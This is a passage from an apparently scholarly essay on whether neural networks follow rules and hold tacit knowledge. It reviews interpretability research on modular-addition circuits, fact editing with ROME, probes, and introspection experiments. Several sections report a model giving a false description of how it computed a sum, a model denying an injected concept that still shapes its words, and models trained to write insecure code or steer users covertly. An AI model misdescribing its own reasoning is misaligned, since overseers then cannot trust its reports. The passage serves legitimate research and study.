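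Quine worried that two rules might fit all the same behaviour. Here a tester can ask every possible question and still not learn from the answers which procedure a network uses. But the procedures differ in the scores that determine the answers and in the effects of intervening. Someone who counts the scores as behaviour could therefore say that behaviour does show which procedure the network uses, much as a speaker's hesitations might reveal something that her verdicts on sentences do not.

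### One algorithm or two?

Later work complicates this example. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the units for a given frequency together. In the Clock network, the pairs of numbers filled a disc, as they do in the Pizza network. If the Clock network added angles at this stage, it should place all pairs with the same sum at a single point on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

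The original description of the Clock passed demanding tests in which researchers intervened on the network, but it may still have been wrong about how the network combines its inputs. The tests were better evidence about the later steps, since nobody disputes that the network scores answers using waves of a few frequencies.

A more general description may cover both procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) likens the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder fits 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second fits 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each frequency in a network gives higher scores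 to a family of answers spread around the clock, and the correct answer is the one that scores highly at every frequency. The families are only approximate because 59 is prime and can't be divided into equal groups.

On this account, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. Whether the networks follow the same rule then depends on how much detail we include when we state the rule. Suppose two children work out 10 + 3 on a clock. One counts on three hours from 10, and the other subtracts 12 from 13. Both know how to add hours, but only the second follows the rule "subtract 12". We can therefore apply Davies's test only after we have stated the rule at a particular level of detail.

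Not every network fits these descriptions. Zhong and colleagues found that only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later analysis.

A rule can also escape notice because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply on a clock face seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, traced this to the waves used in the analysis, which suited addition and not multiplication. According to the paper, the network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. On a clock with seven hours, 3² = 2 and 3³ = 6, so 2 × 6 = 3²⁺³ = 3⁵ = 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is also 5 on that clock.) In terms of exponents, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network. *A Mechanistic Study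 of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures, so they are not limited to networks that receive numbers as symbols.

### Tracing a fact

Language models are much larger, and most of what they learn has no formula to look for. The closest thing to a rule is a fact that ought to govern many answers, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers had already begun to find and rewrite such facts inside models when Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced new methods for doing so in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Dai and colleagues, for example, had identified units tied to particular facts in the language model BERT and used them to edit those facts. Critics have since tested the methods of Meng, Bau and colleagues closely.

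Their method for finding a fact, *causal tracing*, compares three runs of the model on one prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model probably now gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they leave the noise in place but set the activations for one word at one layer back to their recorded values. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable again, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

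They repeated the restored run for each word and layer on 1,000 factual statements, using GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the *feed-forward* layers, which process each word separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues therefore suggested that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up what it has stored about the Space Needle when it reaches the end of the name. Attention, they proposed, later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

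### Rewriting it

To test this idea, they invented *rank-one model editing* (ROME), which treats the weights *W* of one feed-forward layer as a store that turns keys into values. Suppose an engineer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. She first finds the key, *k*, by averaging the activations that go into the store when the model reads "Eiffel Tower" after various short openings. She then searches for a value, *v*, that would make the model answer "Rome" if it came out of the store, while changing as little as possible of what the model otherwise takes the tower to be. Finally, she changes the weights:

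new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the value she wants and the one the store gives now. *C* summarises the keys that turn up in ordinary text, and including it reduces the change's effect on them. The raised T means the list of numbers is turned on its side, so that multiplying it by Λ produces a grid of corrections.

A toy version shows how the formula works and how it can go wrong. Let each key be two numbers and each value one number, with 1 for Paris, 2 for Berlin and 3 for Rome, and leave out *C*. The store has weights (1, 2). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), which gives (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 1, or Paris. The Brandenburg Gate's key is (0, 1), which gives 2, or Berlin. To move the tower to Rome, we have to raise its value by 3 − 1 = 2, so the new weights are (1, 2) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 2). The tower now gives 3 and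 the gate still gives 2. But suppose Notre-Dame's key is (0.9, 0.05), which is similar to the tower's. It gave 1 before the edit and now gives 2.8, close to the value for Rome.

Meng and colleagues therefore tested neighbouring subjects as well as rewordings. They used thousands of false statements and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For neighbours such as Notre-Dame, the old answer had to remain more probable. The table compares ROME with ordinary further training of one layer.

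| | Same wording | Reworded | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) after ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Edits also affected text that the model wrote freely. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Budding reports that after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model described a walk to the tower that went past the Brandenburg Gate. She thinks the stored associations are plausibly causal common factors in Davies's sense.

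### Where the evidence has a gap

Tracing and editing each supply only part of what Davies's test requires. Tracing examines the mechanism the model already had, but on one wording at a time, so it doesn't show that other wordings use the same mechanism. Editing covers many wordings, but it tests a value an engineer has just inserted. That value was chosen because it produces the right output, and the model might use it without having stored the original fact in the same place.

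Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had pointed. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the results across individual facts and found that tracing was a very poor guide to where an edit would succeed. The link stayed very weak even for tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing one that the model already had. A successful edit in one place therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

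The edits also don't carry over to every statement of the same fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, although anyone who believes one accepts the other at once. ROME is therefore better described as changing what the model produces after reading "Space Needle" than as changing the fact about where it is. Meng and colleagues also found that an edited model adds details that have no basis in evidence, so Lister's appearance beside Curie may be a guess that suits a physician rather than an inference from the new fact.

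The success rates themselves look weaker under realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrected wrong answers in newer models with seven or eight billion weights, the largest in any of these experiments. For example, they taught a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Earlier tests had often used *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word and asks it to predict only the next word. A model that would have begun with the wrong name is given "Horacio" and can still get credit for "Coppola". Testers had also cut off each reply at the length of the right answer, which hid any nonsense that followed.

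Without these aids, six editing methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time on one model, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Two of the methods did especially badly and pull the average down. ROME, in a slightly improved version, held up better:

| Model and test | Same wording, old marking | Same wording, realistic | Reworded, old marking | Reworded, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
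| Llama-2-7b, everyday questions | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8b, everyday questions | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama-2-7b, false statements | 99.6% | 83.6% | 45.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8b, false statements | 99.9% | 87.7% | 42.2% | 49.1% |

The last two rows use the collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built. Their score of 96.4% for rewordings counted an edit as successful if the new answer only became more probable than the old one. When the model has to give the new answer itself, it does so for fewer than half of the rewordings, even under the older marking method. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the methods' average success rate fell to about 10%.

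However, an edit can fail because the editing method is imprecise, even if the model has a common mechanism. So these figures remove some of the evidence for causal common factors without providing much evidence against them. There is still good evidence that the model processes a name at a particular stage in a way that affects the answer, and moderate evidence that some rewordings share that stage. Nobody has shown by these methods that one mechanism governs everything a model would say about where the Eiffel Tower is.

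### Several explanations for one network

The tools might single out one rule if the network were small enough to examine completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that compute simple logical functions, including the rule of the staircase lamp. The network for this rule had two middle layers of three units each, so they could check every candidate explanation.

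The researchers found far too many candidate explanations. Many parts of the network, taken alone, reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different procedures for the lamp and looking for each inside the network. A procedure passed if changing one of its steps always had the same effect as changing the matching activations. Both procedures passed with perfect scores, each in several different places.

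Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless. Suppose a lamp network contains both of the circuits described earlier, one that counts raised switches and corrects for two, and one that handles each switch separately. Each circuit supplies half a unit of output when the lamp should be on, and the lamp lights whenever the total is above a quarter of a unit. If we disable either circuit, the lamp still works perfectly because the other supplies enough output. There are two explanations because the network contains two mechanisms, and one could reasonably say that it follows both rules.

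Two incompatible readings that fit the same activations are more troubling, because no further mechanism makes both true. Davies's answer to Quine was that interventions can reveal which rule guides a system. Méloux and colleagues show that passing an intervention test does not establish a unique rule, at least in tiny networks with four possible inputs. A network with more inputs allows more tests, which might eliminate rival readings, but it also has more places where such readings could fit.

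They mention that one could accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network does and shows how to change it. An engineer may be content with that. It is also compatible with part of Davies's account, because a network can have a common mechanism for all its sums even if nobody can say uniquely what each part of that mechanism represents. But a successful test of the rule we happened to think of is not enough reason to credit the network with tacit knowledge of that rule rather than another.

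### Having part of a rule

The network with the 113-hour clock learned its rule in stages. Nanda and colleagues followed it through training by measuring how well it did with only the five key frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 rounds, it memorised its examples without using those frequencies. From then until about round 9,400, its answers to the memorised sums relied increasingly on the frequencies, but it still failed on new sums. Over the next few thousand rounds, it shed the memorised answers and began to succeed on new sums.

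At round 5,000, then, the network had part of a mechanism for addition and a list of memorized answers, and both affected the same outputs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) separates the two by isolating the part of the output that follows the trigonometric pattern and attributing the rest to memory. Such a network is hard to describe without saying that it partly follows the rule. Testing its answers to new sums would not have revealed that partial rule-following.

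The Pizza network's rule was also incomplete, but in a different way. Each circle works for some pairs of numbers and fails for others, so how much of addition the network has mastered depends on how many circles it can use. With one circle it got about a third of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Davies's condition of causal systematicity seems to be either met or not met, because it requires one mechanism to handle all the cases that share a pattern. Some networks that seem to follow a broad rule partly can be described as following narrower rules fully. For example, a model that needs two edits to change the link between the Space Needle and Seattle may have one mechanism that handles all sentences naming the Space Needle first, and another that handles all sentences naming Seattle first.

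That redescription doesn't work for the half-trained adding network, because the mechanism and the memorised list act on the same sums. It also doesn't help when an edit to one fact disturbs its neighbours, since the mechanisms for those facts overlap. In such cases a rule does come in degrees, and an experiment can measure how much of the output depends on the shared mechanism, how many of the relevant inputs it handles, and how much else changes when someone alters it. A network can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, as ROME's edits did when they left most neighbouring facts alone but missed half of the rewordings.

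## Do models know things that they cannot say?

Experiments on rule-following can't show by themselves that a network's knowledge is tacit, because a network that follows a rule may also be able to state it. Whether the knowledge is tacit depends on what the network can say, not on whether its engineers can read its weights. Psychologists have studied gaps between what people do and what they can say since the 1960s, and some of the difficulties they faced have come up again in experiments on language models.

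### Judging strings of letters

The review chapter *Implicit Learning* recounts that Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967 and proposed what became the standard experiment. People study strings of letters without being told that the strings follow an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters can come where. The experimenter then reveals that there are rules and asks them to sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that don't. They typically get about 65% right, compared with 50% by chance, but cannot say what the rules are.

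Dienes and Berry (1997) describe a similar pattern in people who learn to control complex systems. These people can keep a system at a target level but cannot freely explain how they decide what to do. Dienes and Berry call this kind of learning implicit partly because the resulting knowledge is hard to express.

But people may fail to state a rule because they never used it. Suppose a grammar requires a T, then any number of P's, then either X or VS. It allows TPPX and TVS but not TXP. Someone who has only noticed which letters occur side by side will reject TXP, because XP never occurs. She will wrongly accept PPX, in which both pairs are legal but the T is missing. The experiments in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990) suggest that many people judge strings this way. They were very poor at rejecting strings with legal pairs in illegal places, though still better than chance. In another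 experiment, the pairs that people could consciously recognise seemed enough to explain their scores. Their knowledge of the pairs was explicit, but experimenters usually asked about the rules.

In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that a test of what people can state has to ask about the information that produced their answers, and has to be sensitive enough to bring out everything relevant that they could state. Other psychologists look at confidence instead. They conclude that people are unaware of what they know if they beat chance on answers they take to be guesses, or if they are no more accurate when they feel sure.

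Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, distinguished knowledge that is merely *in* a system from knowledge that is available *to* it. Knowledge that only one procedure can use becomes available to the system when other procedures can use it too. Karmiloff-Smith had seen something like this change in children balancing blocks on a rail, some of which had a weight hidden at one end. Four-year-olds balanced the blocks by feel. Many six-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint and said the weighted ones were impossible to balance. They had turned their skill into a theory that they could apply to any block, which temporarily made them worse at the task. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, welcomed the idea of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith doubted that the networks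 of their day did this.

A language model that does not state what guides its output may be unable to, or it may do so if asked a better question. It may also give a false account of what guides it. The knowledge is tacit only if the model is unable to state it, but these cases are easy to confuse.

### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that they don't produce. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers to three models with seven to nine billion weights, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then scored every distinct answer in several ways and compared the right answers with the wrong ones:

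knowledge of a fact = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Some of the scores use only the model's output, such as the probability that it will produce a given answer, or reply "true" when asked whether that answer is correct. Another comes from a probe that reads the model's activations. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 did.

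| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *Pairs in the right order* | | *3 of 8* | *5 of 8* | *8 of 8* |

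On average across the three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Counting only the cases where the model also had less than a 1% chance of producing the right answer lowers that share to 7.2%.

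When Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows such answers "perfectly", they mean that the ranking is perfect. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the best answer a score of only 0.465, so it rated even that answer as more likely wrong than right. The ranking might also come from a superficial cue, since a company's name often appears in the names of its products. That cue would not help with questions about who married whom.

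Some of the gap depends on how the question is asked. In every comparison, the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, just as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. The facts that the models could confirm in this way were therefore available to them. If the models hold any facts that they can't state, these must be among the ones that only the probe picked out.

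### What a probe leaves open

A probe can mislead because it has learned the task itself, or because it detects something other than whether an answer is correct. To check for the first problem, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on the random labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real ones, its success tells us little about the network. Gekhman and colleagues dealt with a related worry by testing their probe only on facts that were absent from its training data, so it can't simply have memorised who makes the B58. They also compared answers to the same question, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which questions were hard for the model.

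The other problem, already seen with the staircase lamp, is that an engineer may decode information that is present in the network but that the network doesn't use. Shanks and St. John found a version of this problem in experiments on people, where a psychologist may ask about rules when her subjects relied on pairs of letters.

Only an intervention can rule this out, and Gekhman and colleagues rely on ranking alone. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2%, for the model's standard answer, to 23.7%. But the researchers, not the model, were using the information. Their results are good evidence that something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence that the model knows the right answers.

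### Adding one way and describing another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, and also intervened on them. They built a second network that imitates the model's activations using *features*, units that respond to something people can usually describe, such as numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features led to an answer.

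Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". The other works on the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

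The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. One example was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model produce the final 5. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The same mechanism therefore contributes to sums, citations and tables of astronomical measurements, which makes it a fair candidate for what Davies called a causal common factor.

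Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false description to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned the explanations from its training text, but developed the two paths because they gave right answers. People can also give false explanations of what they do. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they had chosen it for its knit or fabric, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

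Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. A carrying step could conceivably be hidden in the part it doesn't capture. The model might also have taken "how did you get that?" as a request for a way to get 95, in which case its answer was a good one. Still, it most likely said something false about itself. It might have been able to describe the two paths if asked a different question, but an account that comes from textbooks is unlikely to include a method that textbooks don't teach.

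### Habits that nobody mentioned

In other experiments, reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained on examples of a habit could correctly describe the habit, although none of the examples described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe ones, another to write insecure computer code, and others to steer a conversation until the user says "ring" or "spring", without using the word themselves. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

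They kept the training as light as possible, making only a rank-one correction to a single layer. In a simpler experiment, they left the model's weights unchanged and added one fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its activations. They found these vectors by two methods, so some of the results are ranges.

| Habit | Correct self-descriptions after training | With a steering vector instead |
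|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 76–87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 66% | 64–66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 56% | 53–61% |

These models learned a habit from examples and could then describe it, so what they had learned did not stay tacit. But they may have described it without examining themselves. If the vector pushes the activations towards the idea of risk, the model will both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The choice and the description would then have a common cause, and the model would not have found out about one from the other.

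The description may still count as self-knowledge, because people often answer questions about themselves without looking inward. Gareth Evans pointed out that when someone is asked whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about world politics, not about her own mind. Similarly, a person might find out whether she likes risk by imagining a gamble and noticing whether she wants to take it.

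Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vector for risk did not work for code, since only 18 to 22% of the answers given with it described the model's code as insecure. They conclude that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing one general self-awareness. The test doesn't quite support this, because a model that has received only the vector for risk has presumably not acquired the habit of writing insecure code and would be right to call its code secure.

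In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether a model knows things about itself that other models don't. They trained one model to predict how it would behave in imagined situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. The first model must have drawn on something besides the shared data, but the comparison does not show what.

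### Planted thoughts

To find out whether a model can report what is going on inside it, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of addition, solved this by putting the answer there himself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- It is accurate.
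- It depends on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- It does so internally, and not because the model has read its own earlier words.
- The model has registered that it is in the state, and isn't just blurting out a word that the state makes likely.

To make a vector for a concept, he recorded the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for many other words. He then added this vector to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about. To count as correct, an answer had to report an injected thought before naming its subject. Otherwise, the answer might have been based only on what the model had already written about bread.

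Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study along with Opus 4, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the same vectors did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so the vectors weren't just making it agreeable. Lindsey also let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model then didn't need to claim a detection to mention the injected concept, but it still succeeded 18% of the time.

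He has no direct evidence for the fourth condition, and admits that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised. Injected thoughts are also unlike anything in a model's training. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 answers in 50 suggested that it had recognised the injection.

Many of the failures were denials. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought, and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept was affecting its words while it denied detecting it. Lindsey notes that the model might have been able to detect the concept but been prevented from showing it, for example by a habit of refusing such questions. Some older models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse.

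*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives a stronger reason to distrust a model's denial. Adding an explanation of how a model might access its earlier internal states raised its detection of injected concepts to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Answers to control questions unrelated to introspection shifted less. The explanation could not have revealed which trials contained an injection, so it must have helped the model use information it already had. A model that denies an injection may therefore be able to report it when asked in a better way.

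Injection can also lead a model to give false reports about itself. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that point, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations as well as the text, which is why changing them could make the answer false.

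### What a model can put into words

Planted concepts test whether any route leads from a model's internal states to its reports. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of its ordinary states have such a route. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, turns the activations *h* at one layer into a score for every word:

word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

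Here *J* is the average effect of a small change in *h* on the final layer's activations, at that point in the text or later. *U* is the part of the network that turns final activations into words. (The full formula also rescales the numbers.) Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out the words the model is generally disposed to produce, rather than those it produces in one context.

The researchers split the activations for a concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers replaced the readable part with that of another sport, the new sport entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest had this effect in only 5% of trials, and in none when they kept the concept from re-entering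 the readable part. They had built the lens to find what affects words, so some difference was to be expected, but the other 93% of the variation had almost no influence on what the model reported.

They then showed that a model can use information without this readable part. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and did various tasks with it. The researchers replaced the readable representation of "Spanish" with that of "French".

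| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which now includes a French sentence, switches language | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages, and it also justifies the worry about probes. The lens found the word "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, but changing it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. Someone who only decoded the word during the other tasks would have been wrong to conclude that the model was relying on it. The model must have used some other representation of the language to continue in Spanish.

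In another experiment, the model continued a text that was broken into lines of equal width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers and exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The same exchange now changed the answer to "65". The width had guided the model's output without being in a form that the model could report, but one question was enough to put it into that form. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the width went from being in the system to being available to it.

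The work takes inspiration from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes reportable when the brain broadcasts it widely. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the results and mention that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

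One of their examples comes close to the linguists' idea of tacit knowledge. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. Asked to supply the word, it wrote "unacceptable", and the lens did not detect the label "adjective". The label did appear when the model was asked to name the part of speech, which it did correctly. But naming the part of speech is different from stating the rule that calls for an adjective there, and the lens can't show whether the model could state that rule. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss a rule that takes a whole sentence to express, even if the model could write that sentence.

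## Can a network have tacit knowledge as Polanyi understood it?

If a language model follows a rule it cannot state, the rule would be tacit knowledge in the linguists' sense, provided it is knowledge at all. Polanyi's idea was more demanding. He preferred to write of tacit *knowing*, in which a person relies on some things to attend to something else. A network could follow an unstated rule without doing this.

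### The hammer and the nail

A carpenter driving a nail watches the nail. She also feels the hammer's handle press against her palm and uses that feeling to adjust her next blow, but she doesn't attend to it. In Polanyi's terms, she has *focal* awareness of the nail and *subsidiary* awareness of the pressure, which she uses as a clue. He called this a from-to relation, because she attends from the clue to the nail.

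Nobody can rely on a clue in this way while also attending to it. Polanyi wrote that a pianist can paralyse himself by concentrating on his fingers. The pianist still feels his fingers move, but the movements have lost their connection with the music. In his earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi wrote that the word "table" loses its meaning if you say it twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue.

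Subsidiary awareness may or may not be conscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling her body, though she can't say how she keeps her balance. At the other extreme, the psychologist Hefferline and his colleagues found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. But Polanyi held that focal awareness is always conscious, and that we are necessarily conscious of the direction of the step from the clues to the whole.

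Polanyi called the way we rely on tools and on our bodies *indwelling*. Someone feeling her way in the dark with a stick for the first time notices it jerking against her hand. With practice, she feels the tip of the stick touching things instead. She dwells in the stick as she dwells in her body, which she knows almost entirely by relying on it to attend to other things. He extended the idea to languages, theories and other people's actions. A chess player, for example, enters into a master's thinking by replaying the master's games.

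Knowing also involves commitment. A birdwatcher who recognises a hawk by its flight is claiming that a hawk is really there, which may do things she can't foresee. She can't make this judgement just by following a rule, and she may be wrong, so she has to take responsibility for it. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi argued that even the most exact sciences depend on this personal commitment.

The theory also covers explicit knowledge. A learner who has memorised a driving manual still has to find out which pedal the text refers to and how hard to press it. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. If he is right, a language model that knows that Paris is the capital of France must also have tacit knowledge.

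### Machines and animals

At a symposium in Manchester in October 1949, Polanyi debated with the mathematician Alan Turing and others whether a machine could represent the mind. His prepared statement, which Blum (2010) describes in *Michael Polanyi*, relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Polanyi took this to show that mathematicians can reflect on a set of rules from outside it, which a machine that follows the rules cannot do. Somebody wrote on his typescript that a further formal language could capture this reflection too. Polanyi thought this would only start an endless series in which every new step required informal thought. But Gödel's theorem does not show that people can always take the next step, so it doesn't establish that they differ from machines in this respect.

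By 1966 Polanyi had two other arguments. The first was that people who expected computers to think assumed that mental processes consist of steps somebody can identify and program. This argument has little force against neural networks, because nobody has to identify the steps by which a network recognises a face. The second was that we would rightly refuse to credit a machine with thought and feeling, however perfectly it reproduced their outward signs. He argued that the human mind works in a human body, and that we can know the mind only by dwelling in what that body does.

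The second argument applies to any machine, but it draws a conclusion about what could have a mind from how we know human minds. Polanyi's example of the chess player also counts against it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were doing what other players do when they study a dead master's games, and both had only a series of moves to dwell in.

Polanyi believed that the laws governing one level of a system don't fully determine the level above it. The rules of grammar, for example, don't determine what a speech is about, and the laws of physics don't explain what a watch is for. Likewise, the rules of multiplication don't determine whether a network recognises faces or plays chess. Polanyi therefore couldn't argue that a network lacks tacit knowledge because it only does arithmetic, which is as explicit as anything can be. But a watch has a purpose only because people want to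 know the time, and Polanyi's followers can argue that a network's purpose also comes from what people want.

Polanyi was more willing to attribute tacit powers to animals. He noted that they readily identify members of a class, although they have no language. A lion that springs on a fleeing antelope coordinates its impressions and movements within a second. Héder writes in *Knowing your robot* that Polanyi credited every animal, down to the amoeba, with tacit powers and an "active center" that coordinates what the organism does. Unlike other animals, people can put part of what they know into words.

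If an amoeba can have tacit knowledge, tacit knowing can't require language, a culture or responsibility for one's judgements. It can't require conscious attention either, unless amoebae are conscious. Polanyi's account of people is therefore hard to reconcile with his account of animals. Lowney (2026) offers a solution in *The Rise of the Machine*, describing a "pre-conscious form of tacit knowing" in simple bodily processes, on which later and richer forms build.

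### Layers of clues

Lowney also makes the best case that networks resemble Polanyi's knower. He describes a portrait of the civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells made up of many small photographs of other women. Viewers lose sight of Wells when they look at a single photograph, and see only patches of colour when they look even closer. Each level supplies clues to the one above. A network's layers likewise turn inputs that mean little by themselves into an output such as a name.

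He compares training to practising a martial art. A student may try for months to follow her instructor's advice before she suddenly discovers how to put the power of her hips into a punch. Repeated correction likewise gives a network a skill that nobody wrote into it as a rule. Engineers can't say what most of the network's intermediate units contribute, just as the student can't list the clues she relies on.

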